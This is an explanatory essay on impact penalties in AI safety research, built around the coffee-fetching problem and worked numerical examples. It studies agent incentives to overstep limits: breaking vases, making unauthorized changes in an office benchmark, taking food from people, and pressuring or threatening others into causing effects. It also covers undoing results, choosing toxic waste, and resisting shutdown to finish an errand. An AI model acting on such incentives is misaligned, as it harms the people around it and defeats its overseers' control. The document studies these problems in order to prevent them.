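# The coffee-fetching problem: why a penalty on all change counts against the task itself

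## What an impact penalty is and what it is for

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. Some papers call it an impact regulariser. It is meant to keep an agent with a narrow task from accidentally damaging things the task description leaves out. Researchers in AI safety have discussed the idea since at least 2012, mostly for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The coffee-fetching problem is an objection to the idea. Delivering a cup of coffee to somebody's desk also changes the world, so a penalty on all change counts against the task as well as the damage.

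### A reward for one task

In reinforcement learning, a *state* is a description of the agent's surroundings at one moment, such as where the robot and the box are and whether the vase is whole. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and it leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, according to a rule the designer wrote. A *policy* is the agent's way of choosing an action in each state, and training is a search for the policy that yields the most reward over time.

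*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a survey of accident risks in machine learning, gives the standard illustration. A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. To use invented numbers, suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for every step. The straight path through the vase takes four steps and earns 6 points, while the path around it takes six steps and earns 4. Training therefore settles on the policy that breaks the vase, because the vase's condition doesn't affect the reward.

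Amodei and colleagues conclude that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the others, and that an agent optimising it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage on the task. Better training on the same objective does not prevent this. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) covers only the damage that would remain if the agent were given the best possible policy for the reward as written. The broken vase is damage of this kind, because the best policy for that reward breaks it.

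Current software agents also sometimes complete a task but change things they should have left alone. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 large language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In one type of task, the user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and the agent may wrongly comment on a linked internal ticket as well, though the user never mentioned it. Across 2,211 runs, the models met the goal 89.2% of the time, and 12.8% of those successful runs also included a change that the user had not authorised. That figure falls to 4.1% when tasks with ambiguous instructions are excluded. The lower figure is probably fairer here, because the ambiguous tasks had no real goal to meet and the benchmark treated any change before a clarifying question as a violation. The benchmark counts breaches of permission but does not estimate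 how much harm they did.

### Why a list of forbidden effects falls short

The obvious repair is to take points off for a broken vase. This works, for vases. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and Amodei and colleagues doubt that a designer could identify and penalise every possible disruption. (The office benchmark could score its agents only because its makers wrote out, task by task, which changes the user had authorised. An agent at large in somebody's inbox comes with no such record.)

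The list also gets longer as the agent gets more capable. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start with goals that look harmless, such as filtering the spam in an account or curing a person's cancer. A weak system would pursue these roughly as people expect. A very powerful one could also filter spam by shutting down the internet, or get rid of the cancer by killing the patient and destroying all her cells. So the designer adds a clause against killing people, then one against imprisoning them, then something about happiness and free will, and has to add more as the system becomes able to do more. *Low impact*, a page from the online alignment encyclopedia Arbital, makes a related point about blacklists. A list of things to leave alone covers what the agent could affect when the list was written, so it misses anything new the agent later becomes able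 to affect.

Lindner and colleagues explain the difficulty by splitting the reward into two parts. The first concerns the task, which the designer has thought about because it is the reason for building the agent. The second concerns how the agent should treat its environment whatever the task, and it has to cover everything that could happen beyond the task. They connect this with the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about specifying what stays the same when something else changes.

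The argument for using a penalty on change as a decent stand-in for that second part is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. An agent that disturbs those surroundings without regard to anyone's wishes should therefore make them worse on average. Side effects are also similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a penalty that works for one might work for the other.

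This argument is about averages, and it leaves open whether any particular change is bad. An impact penalty is attractive because it may be simple to specify. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, described work on side effects as a minimalistic form of value alignment, because human values are complicated and a general heuristic such as low impact might be easier to capture. The *Low impact* page presents the same idea as a hope that "have fewer side effects" has a simpler core than "avoid bad effects", but acknowledges that nobody yet knew how to state that core compactly.

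### The general form

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at time step $t$ as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the ordinary task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the world is in afterwards. The penalty itself has three parts:

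- The **baseline**, $s'_{t+1}$, is the state with which the penalty compares the actual one. It might be the state at the start, or the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing.
- The **deviation measure**, $d$, is the function that turns the difference between the two states into a number.
- The **penalty weight**, $\beta$, sets how much that number counts against the task reward. Some papers write $\lambda$ or $\mu$.

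According to Lindner and colleagues, this form covers most of the proposals in the literature. It is useful because a designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and so ask which of the two is responsible when a penalised agent misbehaves.

How the environment is represented and how distance is measured both affect what counts as a change. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a room with a spinning fan, which could be treated as either unchanging or constantly changing, depending on these choices.

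The formula does what its designers want in the example of the robot with the box. Suppose $d$ counts broken objects, which is much cruder than any serious proposal, and the penalty is applied once, at the end. The straight path then earns $6 - \beta$ and the way round still earns 4, so the robot walks round the vase if $\beta$ is above 2. The reward doesn't have to mention vases, although someone had to decide that $d$ should count breakage. This $d$ also ignores the fact that the box has moved.

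### The vase and the omelette

Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as "a disruption of the agent's environment that is unnecessary for achieving its objective". In her examples, a robot that bumps into a vase and breaks it while carrying boxes causes a side effect, because it could easily have gone round the vase. A cooking robot that breaks eggs to make an omelette does not, because there is no other way to make one.

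Both robots do something irreversible, and the damage is about equal, but only the robot that broke the vase had another way to reach its objective. Whether breaking something counts as a side effect therefore depends on the task. A cooking robot has to crack an egg, but if a robot crushed the same egg while wiping the worktop, that would be a side effect.

The omelette example also shows why these proposals use a penalty instead of a hard constraint, a rule the agent may not break for any reward. Engineers often write safety requirements as hard constraints, and Krakovna and colleagues agree that this works well when engineers know exactly what the agent must avoid. But hard constraints are too rigid as a general guard against side effects. A rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid the omelette, however high the reward, because no sequence of actions can put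 the eggs back in their shells.

Unlike a constraint, a penalty can be outweighed by a large enough reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a penalty that is larger than the small gain from walking through the vase but smaller than the large gain from making the omelette. With the same crude count of broken objects, suppose that an omelette gives a reward of 100 and takes three eggs. Cooking scores $100 - 3\beta$ and standing idle scores 0, so the robot cooks as long as $\beta$ is below about 33. Any weight between 2 and 33 therefore protects the vase and still lets the robot make the omelette.

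The definition of a side effect depends on whether a disruption was necessary, but no term in the formula represents necessity. The deviation measure compares two states of the world without taking the task into account. It assigns the same penalty to three broken eggs as to three broken vases, and breaking the eggs is worthwhile only if the reward is large enough to outweigh that penalty.

### From low-impact agents to measurable penalties

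The idea began informally, in a post on the discussion site LessWrong. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Stuart Armstrong (2012) asked readers for help making "reduced impact" computable. In his set-up, one AI writes the program for a second. The program travels down a wire on which a random event has a small chance of erasing it, which gives two worlds to compare, one with the second AI and one without. The first AI is to maximise some modest goal, such as making up to a thousand paperclips, while minimising a penalty for the difference between the two worlds. An early commenter objected that a huge penalty over the state of the whole world would lead to an AI that exerts a great deal of power, for instance by deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out the butterfly effects of its own existence.

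By 2016, several research programmes included the question. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) used the task of painting all cars pink, where the difficulty is getting pink cars without also getting a universe full of them. In a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor and colleagues (2016) listed as an open problem which objectives would lead a system to avoid an overly large impact.

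Amodei and colleagues took up the idea the same year, under the name "impact regularizer". They said they wanted the agent to prefer less disruptive ways of reaching its goal, or to work within a limited budget of impact, rather than to have no impact at all. An agent that avoids the penalty by leaving the task undone therefore fails by their standard. They also rejected the simplest version, a penalty on distance from the initial state, because it would make the agent resist change from every other source, including other people. For a first experiment, they suggested a toy world with a block to move and many vases in the way, arranged differently each time.

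The paper by Armstrong and Levinstein is dated 2015, but later papers usually date it to 2017. Armstrong (2017), in *[LINK] Paper on reduced impact ideas*, announced it as a write-up of earlier ideas. It gives the AI the utility function $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ is the active goal, $R$ the penalty for impact and $\mu$ the weight. The baseline is the world in which nobody ever succeeded in turning the AI on. One proposal for $R$ is to track millions or even billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, expecting that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. The paper names two challenges for the whole approach: defining low impact, and making sure that the impact is not *too* low for the AI to do useful work.

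Armstrong and Levinstein argued mostly in the abstract. From 2018 on, researchers proposed measures that a program could compute, and tested them. Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability, which measures how many states have become harder to reach than they were from the baseline. They tested it in gridworlds, tiny simulated environments made of squares, and were careful not to claim a complete solution to the side effects problem. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals.

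The measures have been used less outside such small worlds. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) says they are limited to relatively simple environments because they require an observable state, and an agent in an open-ended setting cannot observe everything it might affect. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly examined unwanted changes by language-model agents during evaluation, after training.

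## Why the penalty falls on the coffee as well as on the mess

People give an agent a task because they want something to be different afterwards, so a penalty on all change costs a coffee-fetching robot points even if it breaks nothing on the way. This can distort the robot's behaviour in two ways. The robot may do nothing, because doing nothing costs nothing. Or it may pick its method by how many things each method disturbs, and buy a coffee because making one would disturb more. (Depending on what designers compare the robot with, it may also undo its work after collecting the reward, for instance by pouring the coffee away.)

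Coffee also appears in a separate argument, about self-preservation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell remarked that "you can't get coffee if you're dead", a line Alexander Turner quotes in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), his post proposing attainable utility preservation. Russell's point is that a robot with almost any errand has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't finish the errand once it is off. The coffee-fetching problem is different because it would arise even if nobody ever wanted to switch the robot off.

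### Making coffee and buying it

Suppose designers give a robot 10 points for putting a cup of coffee on its owner's desk, and subtract $\beta$ for each feature of the world that differs from how it would be if the robot had done nothing. The robot can make the coffee in the kitchen, which changes four features: there is coffee on the desk, the beans are gone, there is a used filter in the bin, and the pot is dirty. Or it can buy a cup from a café, which changes two: there is coffee on the desk, and some money is gone. Making the coffee scores $10 - 4\beta$, buying it scores $10 - 2\beta$, and doing nothing scores 0.

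| | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 3$ | $\beta = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make coffee | 6 | −2 | −14 |
| Buy coffee | 8 | 4 | −2 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, making and buying the coffee tie at 10, but the robot does not make it at any positive penalty weight $\beta$. It buys the coffee when $\beta$ is between 0 and 5 and does nothing when $\beta$ is above 5.

The omelette case was easier because any penalty weight between 2 and 33 protected the vase and still let the robot cook the eggs. Here, if the owner wants a fresh pot of coffee from her own kitchen, changing the weight will not get her one.

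### The result and the route

The coffee on the desk costs $\beta$ whether the robot makes it or buys it. Subtracting one score from the other gives

$$(10 - 4\beta) - (10 - 2\beta) = -2\beta,$$

and the charge for the served coffee has cancelled out. The preference for buying comes entirely from the instrumental effects, the changes that each method makes on the way to the result. Making has three of these (beans, filter and pot) and buying has one (money). If the served coffee cost nothing, making would score $10 - 3\beta$ and buying $10 - \beta$, and the robot would still buy.

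The penalty on the served coffee lowers the value of both active options by the same amount and leaves inaction at 0, so the robot gives up at a weight of 5 instead of 10. The example therefore has two faults, a push towards inaction and a bias between methods, and fixing one may not fix the other.

In a real task, the penalty for the result could be much larger than the penalty for changing one feature, because results have consequences. Lindner and colleagues point out that the consequences of a task are often the reason for doing it, and that designers can assign a reward to every one of them only in simple tasks. The agent gets no reward for the consequences that designers leave out, but these still differ from the baseline, so they can add to the penalty.

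The robot's owner, for instance, wants coffee to stay awake and finish some work. Suppose the served coffee leads to eight further changes, such as an empty cup, a finished letter and a reply from whoever receives it. If the penalty covers them all, buying scores $10 - 10\beta$ and the robot stays idle at any weight above 1. It would lose fewer points if the coffee went cold on the desk. A penalty that covers later effects therefore tends to be largest for the results that people use most.

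Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised a larger version of this problem with Victoria Krakovna. If an AI system produces a cure for cancer, the people it cures live longer and go on to do things, and if it invents something like the internet, people do a great deal with it. Writing all those good consequences into a reward seemed very hard to him. Krakovna agreed that it was difficult, and added that the good consequences can be hard to separate from side effects. Some cases are clear. In one they discussed, an agent sets up a nuclear power plant that also causes pollution, which nobody would call an intended effect.

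Filan later asked Turner, also on AXRP (2021), whether distinguishing instrumental from terminal actions would help. Under this distinction, opening the front door to go shopping is only a means of getting to the shop, so an agent should cancel out the effects of leaving the door open. If the task is to cure cancer, the cure is the goal and its effects are desirable by default, so the agent should leave them alone. Turner could imagine this working for practical purposes but doubted it as a general solution, because he expected it to become messy and leave exploitable edge cases.

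The coffee example involves few enough changes to sort by hand into result and mess, but even here one can be hard to classify. Suppose the robot brews a full pot and the owner drinks one cup. The leftover coffee might be a second cup she is glad to have, or something she has to pour away. The robot took the same steps either way, so a record of those steps would not show whether the leftover coffee is part of the result or part of the mess.

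### What counts as one change

The preference for buying also depends on which changes the designers count. The café used beans and a filter and dirtied a pot as well. If those changes count, buying the coffee changes five features, including the money, and scores $10 - 5\beta$. The robot then makes the coffee at every weight between 0 and 2.5 and does nothing above 2.5. The designers could also treat the beans, the filter and the pot as a single feature, the state of the owner's kitchen. Making the coffee then changes two features and ties with buying it if the designers leave out the café's kitchen.

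The example is therefore weak evidence that penalised robots would prefer shops to kitchens, but better evidence that the choice of which changes to count can reverse the robot's decision without any difference in what happens. It is sensible to leave out the café's beans, because the owner doesn't care about them and the café is in business to use them up. But a plain count of features doesn't include these facts about what people want.

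Counting in finer detail doesn't solve the problem. Lindner and colleagues note that many real environments are chaotic, meaning that a small disturbance can greatly change the later state. If the measure covers details such as air currents, a robot that moves at all may change an enormous number of features. Both ways of getting coffee then score 10 minus a very large multiple of $\beta$. The robot stays where it is unless $\beta$ is tiny, in which case a broken vase hardly affects the score. Coarser features help, but Lindner and colleagues warn that a small disturbance can still change them, for instance by altering the weather.

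They also describe a case in which measuring the amount of change leads to a harmful choice. An AI system runs a chemical plant that can make its product through several reactions, each with different waste. The system earns reward in proportion to the plant's output and loses points for the mass of waste released, compared with a plant that isn't running. As an example with invented quantities, suppose one reaction releases 2 kilograms of a toxic compound per batch and another releases 5 kilograms of oxygen, with the same output. If the penalty is $\beta$ per kilogram, the system loses $2\beta$ for the toxic reaction and $5\beta$ for the harmless one, so it chooses the toxic one.

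This is the make-or-buy choice again, with mass in place of a count of features. Both reactions produce the same result, so the choice between them depends on their instrumental effects, and the measure includes the amount of waste but not how bad it is. The plant example is more worrying because the penalty leads the plant to poison its surroundings, whereas a robot that buys coffee when it could have made some has probably harmed nobody.

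### Effects that pass through other people

If the penalty leaves out the café's beans, the robot loses points only for what it does itself, whereas if it includes them, the robot also loses points for what other people do as a result. Turner argued that both rules give the agent a bad incentive, a dilemma he summarises in *Towards a New Impact Measure*. An agent that penalises itself for all effects on the world has an incentive to stop its environment, and any other agents in it, from producing them, a tendency Turner calls *clinginess*. If the agent can instead model other agents and leave their effects out, it has an incentive to get them to cause effects that it would be penalised for causing itself.

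Krakovna gave an example of this kind of interference on AXRP. Suppose designers reward an agent for keeping as many states of the world reachable as possible, and a person nearby is about to eat a sandwich. Once she eats it, no state that involves the sandwich is reachable, so the agent has a reason to take it away from her. Krakovna and her co-authors built a similar gridworld, in which a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a human who will eat it, while the agent only has to get to the other side. An agent rewarded for keeping states reachable has a reason to push the sushi off the belt.

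In the sushi case, comparing the actual world with one in which the agent does nothing helps, because the human eats the sushi in both worlds and the agent loses no points for letting it happen. With the coffee, the same comparison still leads to a penalty. If the robot had done nothing, there would have been no coffee to drink, so an empty cup still counts as a change. A robot that collects its 10 points on delivery, and loses points for whatever the owner does next, would score better if she never touched the cup. This assumes that it could keep her from drinking without changing even more, which might not be easy.

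Buying from a café is a mild case of the opposite problem. The barista does the grinding and brewing, so only two changes count against the robot instead of four. The barista has agreed to this and is paid for it, so few people would object. But suppose the robot gets a houseguest to make the coffee and carry it to the desk. If other people's effects don't count, no changes count against the robot, and it scores the full 10 points whatever the penalty's weight, even though the kitchen ends up exactly as it would have if the robot had made the coffee.

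The score is also the same whether the robot asks politely or threatens the guest, if speech adds no penalty. A designer could add a rule against threats, and then perhaps rules against lies and pestering. To write those rules, the designer would have to decide which kinds of influence over people are acceptable.

Another suggestion is to treat people differently from the rest of the environment. Filan raised this with Turner on AXRP, using the example of wind that blows in through an open door and makes a mess of the house. An agent should counteract what the wind does, but not what people do with a technology it has made for them. Turner had the same doubts about this proposal as about instrumental and terminal actions. He thought it might be good enough in practice, but he didn't expect a clean general solution from it.

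The dilemma is an argument about incentives, and it does not establish how strong they would be in a trained agent or whether the agent could easily act on them. Turner still worried that he had argued himself out of a job, because the dilemma seemed to be strong evidence that no simple idea underlies "impact". He later decided that the mistake was to think in terms of effects on the world. He wrote that impact "isn't about a list of variables" and proposed measuring changes in the agent's ability to achieve various goals. If he is right, the dilemma counts against penalties on physical change, such as the one in the coffee example, but some other kind of penalty might still work.

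### "Get me coffee" and "make me coffee"

Whether the robot is wrong to buy coffee depends on what its owner asked for. "Make me coffee" does not permit a trip to the café, but "Get me coffee" does, and an owner who put it that way may be quite happy with café coffee. In that case the robot has followed its instructions and left her kitchen undisturbed, which is roughly what designers want from an impact penalty.

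The wording also affects whether the used beans are a side effect. Krakovna defines a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for the objective. Under "make me coffee", using the beans is necessary, like breaking the eggs for the omelette. Under "get me coffee", it is unnecessary if the café is open, because the robot could have bought a cup.

But by the same reasoning, spending the money was unnecessary too, because the robot could have used the beans. With its two methods, the robot can avoid either change but not both. The definition works well for the vase, since the robot can walk round it by taking a couple of extra steps, without breaking anything else. It is less helpful when the robot can avoid one disruption only by causing another, because somebody then has to judge whether the owner would rather give up her beans or her money.

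In the talk *Epistemic Side Effects*, the computer scientist Sheila McIlraith describes negative side effects as "undesirable changes to the world that are allowed by the explicit objective", and one of her examples is a robot told to get a cup of coffee. On this definition, the wording of the request determines which changes the robot may make, and the owner's preferences determine which of those are undesirable. Using up the beans would be a negative side effect if, for example, the owner was saving the last of the bag for guests, but probably not if she had a cupboard full of them.

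A designer can build the stricter wording into the reward by giving the 10 points only for coffee that the robot brews in the owner's kitchen. Buying coffee then scores $-2\beta$, so the robot never does it. The robot brews coffee at any weight below 2.5 and does nothing above that. The new wording removes the unwanted substitute, but it also halves the range of weights at which the owner gets any coffee.

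It doesn't remove the bias between methods either. The robot could stir a spoonful of instant coffee into hot water, which changes two features, the coffee on the desk and the level in the jar. Instant coffee scores $10 - 2\beta$ and beats filter coffee for the same reason that buying did. The designer can ask for filter coffee, then specify its strength so that the robot doesn't use too few beans. Each addition rules out one substitute, much as each entry on a list of forbidden effects rules out one kind of damage. The coffee on the desk still incurs a penalty of $\beta$ under all of these wordings.

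## The answer that a large enough reward outweighs the penalty

The simplest reply to the coffee-fetching problem is that a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. The robot earns 10 points for the coffee, so it will make the necessary changes if the penalty for them is less than 10 points. Nobody needs to mark the served coffee as intended, because the reward already does that. Krakovna and colleagues reason that the task reward indicates whether the agent has achieved its objective, so designers can separate intended effects from side effects by adjusting the penalty weight $\beta$.

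This reply has merit. If most side effects bring small gains, as breaking the vase does, and most necessary changes bring large ones, as breaking the eggs does, designers can separate the two with a single number, $\beta$, which they have to choose anyway. They don't have to list either kind of change.

### Charging for change or capping it

The reply depends on using a penalty rather than a hard constraint, which would forbid the omelette at any reward. A looser constraint would cap the amount of change and let the robot collect as much reward as it can within the cap. Suppose the cap is four features, just enough to make coffee. If the robot buys a cup instead, it changes only two, so it can also break two vases without losing any reward. Under a penalty, each broken vase lowers the robot's score by $\beta$, no matter how little else the robot has changed.

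A cap does have one advantage, which is that it holds however large the reward is. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for every cup, without limit, and each cup changes four features. At $\beta = 1$ it gains 6 points per cup after the penalty, so it keeps making coffee as long as it can get beans. Armstrong and Levinstein guard against this by bounding the reward at a level the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, while leaving the penalty unbounded. A robot that earns 10 points for the first cup and nothing for later ones stops after one cup.

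The two approaches are closely related mathematically. Lindner and colleagues note that $\beta$ can be read as a Lagrange multiplier, the weight at which the best behaviour under the penalty is also the best under some constraint. A designer who finds it easier to set a limit on change than to choose a weight could therefore start with the limit and derive the weight from it.

### The range of weights that works

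In Daniel Filan's test case for the omelette problem, a system has some wheat and the task of making white bread. It must first grind the wheat, which can't be undone. The system can grind the wheat or do nothing. Filan would prefer that it grind the wheat, or perhaps ask a person first, because many kinds of interesting tasks involve irreversible changes. Every method he knew of could pass the test, but many would fail if the designer set the penalty too high.

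A system with no penalty would also pass the bread case, because the test contains nothing else for it to damage. Passing therefore shows only that $\beta$ is low enough, and a designer needs a single weight that is also high enough to pass the vase case.

Let $g$ be what the agent gains from a side effect, such as the time it saves by walking through the vase, and let $p$ be the extra penalty for that side effect. The agent avoids the damage if $g < \beta p$. Let $R$ be the reward for the task and $P$ the penalty for the changes the task requires. The agent does the task if $R > \beta P$. Both conditions hold when

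$$\frac{g}{p} < \beta < \frac{R}{P}.$$

Suppose the café is closed, so the robot can only make coffee or do nothing. Making coffee earns 10 points and changes four features. Taking the shortcut through the vase earns another 0.1 points and changes a fifth feature. The robot makes coffee without breaking the vase only if the penalty per changed feature, $\beta$, is between 0.1 and 2.5. At $\beta = 1$, it scores 6 by walking round the vase and 5.1 by walking through it, so it walks round. At $\beta = 0.05$, the scores are 9.8 and 9.85, so it breaks the vase. At $\beta = 3$, it would score −2 even by walking round the vase, so it does nothing.

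The weight $\beta$ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of change, so a usable weight exists only if the task brings in more reward per unit than the damage does. Suppose another task is also worth 10 points but has a penalty of 200, perhaps because its result has many consequences. The upper limit on $\beta$ falls to 0.05, but protecting the vase still requires a weight above 0.1, so no $\beta$ works.

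The designer might then raise the reward. If the task earns 1,000 points and the shortcut still gains only 0.1, the upper limit rises to 5 and there is a usable range again. Raising the reward works when the gain from the damage does not depend on the size of the reward.

Damage often makes the task more likely to succeed, though. Suppose the careful route succeeds nine times in ten and the route through the vase always succeeds. The gain from breaking the vase is then a tenth of the task reward. Multiplying the reward by 100 therefore multiplies by 100 both the penalty the agent will accept for the intended changes and the extra penalty it will accept for breaking the vase. The same happens when an agent running a factory earns reward for each unit and a damaging method produces more units. A reward large enough to outweigh the penalty for the intended changes can also outweigh the penalty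 for any damage that makes success more likely.

The weight on the penalty also has to be high enough to deter every side effect the agent might cause, so the side effect with the highest ratio of gain to penalty sets the lower limit. If a shortcut in the kitchen gains 5 points and changes one feature, deterring it takes a weight above 5, and at that weight the robot no longer makes coffee. To know the highest ratio, the designer would have to know the side effects in advance, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

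For some measures, $p$ is zero. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a measure of how hard it is to return to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so a robot that has ground the coffee beans has already incurred the maximum penalty. Breaking the vase adds nothing to that penalty, so no weight on the penalty, however large, protects the vase.

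### Why the robot still goes to the café

The upper limit of 2.5 on $\beta$ assumes that the only alternative to making coffee is doing nothing. When the café is open, the robot prefers buying coffee to making it at every positive $\beta$. To get the robot to make coffee instead, the designer has to add a bonus $b$ for coffee it makes itself. Making then scores $10 + b - 4\beta$ and buying scores $10 - 2\beta$, so the bonus has to be larger than $2\beta$.

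With a bonus of 3, making coffee beats doing nothing at any penalty weight below 3.25, but the robot makes it only below 1.5. Between 1.5 and 5, it buys coffee instead. Turner proved the general rule in his work on penalty strength: an agent moves to a more rewarding and more disruptive plan once $\beta$ falls below the *extra* reward divided by the *extra* penalty, which here is 3/2, or 1.5. A designer who compares each plan only with doing nothing will therefore overestimate how heavy the penalty can be. To set the bonus, the designer also needs to know how much the owner minds café coffee.

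Adjusting the weight does not help either in the chemical plant that Lindner and colleagues describe, where the toxic reaction releases less mass than the harmless one. The plant doesn't run if the weight is high, and it may release toxic waste if the weight is lower.

A large reward also doesn't protect the result after the agent has collected it. A comment on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, grants that a high reward would outweigh the penalty for a sufficiently useful action, then gives the example of an agent that deflects an asteroid. People go on acting afterwards, whereas in the world without the agent no one would be left to act. The difference between the two worlds keeps growing, and the agent, having already collected its reward for the deflection, has an incentive to cancel that difference.

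### Finding the weight

Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a penalty weight so large that the AI does nothing, then reducing it until the AI does something useful. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) suggest much the same for attainable utility preservation, to lower the risk of deploying an agent that isn't conservative enough.

Armstrong and Levinstein don't consider the procedure especially safe. A designer could spend a million steps in the range where the AI does nothing, then jump over the safe range into the dangerous one with the next step. Even a wide safe range is easy to miss. If the designer of the coffee robot starts at 9 and subtracts 3 each time, the robot does nothing at 9, 6 and 3, then walks through the vase at 0. Lindner and colleagues raise the same objection to any fixed step size and extend it to other common tuning methods.

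Halving the weight would be better. From 9 she would try 4.5 and then 2.25, which works. Halving cannot skip a range whose upper end is more than twice its lower end, but it is hard to know whether the range is that wide.

Turner worked out a condition for this that needs only a few rough figures. Suppose scores on the task run from 0 to 1, and doing nothing has no impact. Some good plan scores 0.3 more than the lowest score the designer would accept and has an impact of at most 1. Every catastrophic plan has an impact of at least 10. Once $\beta$ is below 0.3, the good plan beats every plan with an unacceptably low score. A catastrophic plan gains at most 1 point and incurs a penalty of at least $10\beta$, so it can't beat doing nothing until $\beta$ is below 0.1. When $\beta$ is between 0.1 and 0.3, the agent does something acceptable, and a designer who halves the weight each time will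 reach a weight in that range.

This result is useful because the designer doesn't need to know every plan available to the agent. But it assumes that the measure gives catastrophes at least ten times the impact of good plans, which somebody has to establish separately. It also fixes only the ratio between the two ends of the range. A starting weight that merely sounds cautious may already be below both ends, so Turner suggests starting with an allowance as small as the impact of making one paperclip.

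Whether a weight is small depends on the units. If designers switch to a measure that counts a thousand details for every feature, the coffee robot's range shifts from 0.1–2.5 to 0.0001–0.0025. Turner and colleagues deal with this by dividing the penalty by a reference amount, such as the penalty for a mild action. If that action is picking up a spoon, its penalty also grows a thousandfold under the finer measure, so the change cancels out. The range is no wider, but the designer has a better idea of where to look for it.

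In their experiments, they instead divided the penalty by the agent's total ability to pursue its other goals if it did nothing. Reaching the goal ended the episode and removed all of that ability, so the final reward was $1 - \beta$, and no agent with a weight $\beta$ above 1 finished by reaching the goal. This upper limit comes from the way the episodes end and would be the same for a task that disrupted almost nothing, though it is convenient to know it in advance.

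*Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents to change chosen variables in their surroundings and leave the others alone. It divides the weight by the range of values each variable can take, so a variable that runs from 0 to 100 can't swamp one that runs from 0 to 1. Somebody still has to pick the overall weight, and the paper uses 10 for two of its algorithms and 2 for a third.

Krakovna and colleagues chose the weight for each penalty in each gridworld by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one with the best average performance. They measured performance with a score that the agent never saw, which reflected what the designers wanted, including whether the agent had done the task safely. This is a fair way to compare penalties, since each gets its best weight. It helps less with choosing a weight in practice, because a designer who could already score the damage could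 put that score into the reward and do without an impact penalty.

A more recent proposal adjusts the weight while the agent is working. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, observe that attainable utility preservation has no principled way to choose a weight that meets a given safety target. Their method raises the weight after a harmful action and lowers it after a harmless one. It relies on a harmless default action, which the agent always takes once the weight exceeds the highest ratio of gain to penalty among its options. The coffee robot stops fetching coffee at the same limit. The method keeps the long-run rate of harm near a target, but something has to detect the harm first, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

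All these procedures are meant to find a workable weight, but Armstrong and Levinstein suspect that in many cases none exists. People might report and discuss the mere fact that an AI had done something, and this might affect economic policy, philosophy or the future development of AI. If the penalty covers those effects, every visible action incurs a large penalty, and the AI must either do nothing or have a large impact.

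### When every action looks large

In the chaotic environments that Lindner and colleagues describe, the workable range can disappear even if nobody notices the agent. Suppose the robot changes a million small features by disturbing the air as it moves. Making coffee now changes 1,000,004 features, which lowers the upper limit on $\beta$ to about 0.00001. Breaking the vase still adds only about one feature, so the lower limit stays at 0.1. The robot does nothing unless the weight is below the upper limit. At such a low weight, the penalty barely restrains it, because it loses only a hundred-thousandth of a point for breaking the vase and gains a tenth of a point by taking the shortcut.

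Dividing by the penalty for a mild action, such as picking up a spoon, doesn't help here, because that action disturbs the air too. Making coffee then has a penalty of about 1 whether or not the vase gets broken.

If the shortcut gains no more than 0.1 points, a reward of more than about 100,000 points for the coffee would still reopen the range of workable weights in theory. With a reward of 200,000 points and a weight of 0.15, the robot fetches the coffee and doesn't break the vase just to save time. But it would break the vase to raise its chance of delivering the coffee by one in a million, since that is worth 0.2 points and the penalty for the vase is 0.15.

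How much this matters depends on which actions the environment is sensitive to. Lindner and colleagues distinguish typical actions, which an agent needs for many different tasks, from atypical ones. An agent can't operate normally if moving about has an enormous measured impact, but the penalty interferes much less if only firing an onboard weapon does.

The problem also gets worse as agents improve. A robot that can't predict how its movements affect the weather isn't penalized for those effects, so it carries on, while one with a powerful physics engine could foresee them and stay still. Making the agent worse at prediction would be a poor remedy, since it needs to foresee side effects to avoid them. A more advanced system might also replace the coarse features its designers chose with finer ones that improve its predictions, and the designers would then lose control over the level of detail.

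Armstrong and Levinstein give an example in which even a very coarse feature changes. An AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a close election. He votes for Alice instead of Bob, partly because he had apricots instead of biscuits, and Alice wins. They think this should not count as high impact, because many minor events could have swung such an election. They therefore propose comparing the probabilities of outcomes, so that an effect matters only if it was predictable beforehand. Lindner and colleagues considered this promising in 2021 but knew of no impact penalty that had implemented it.

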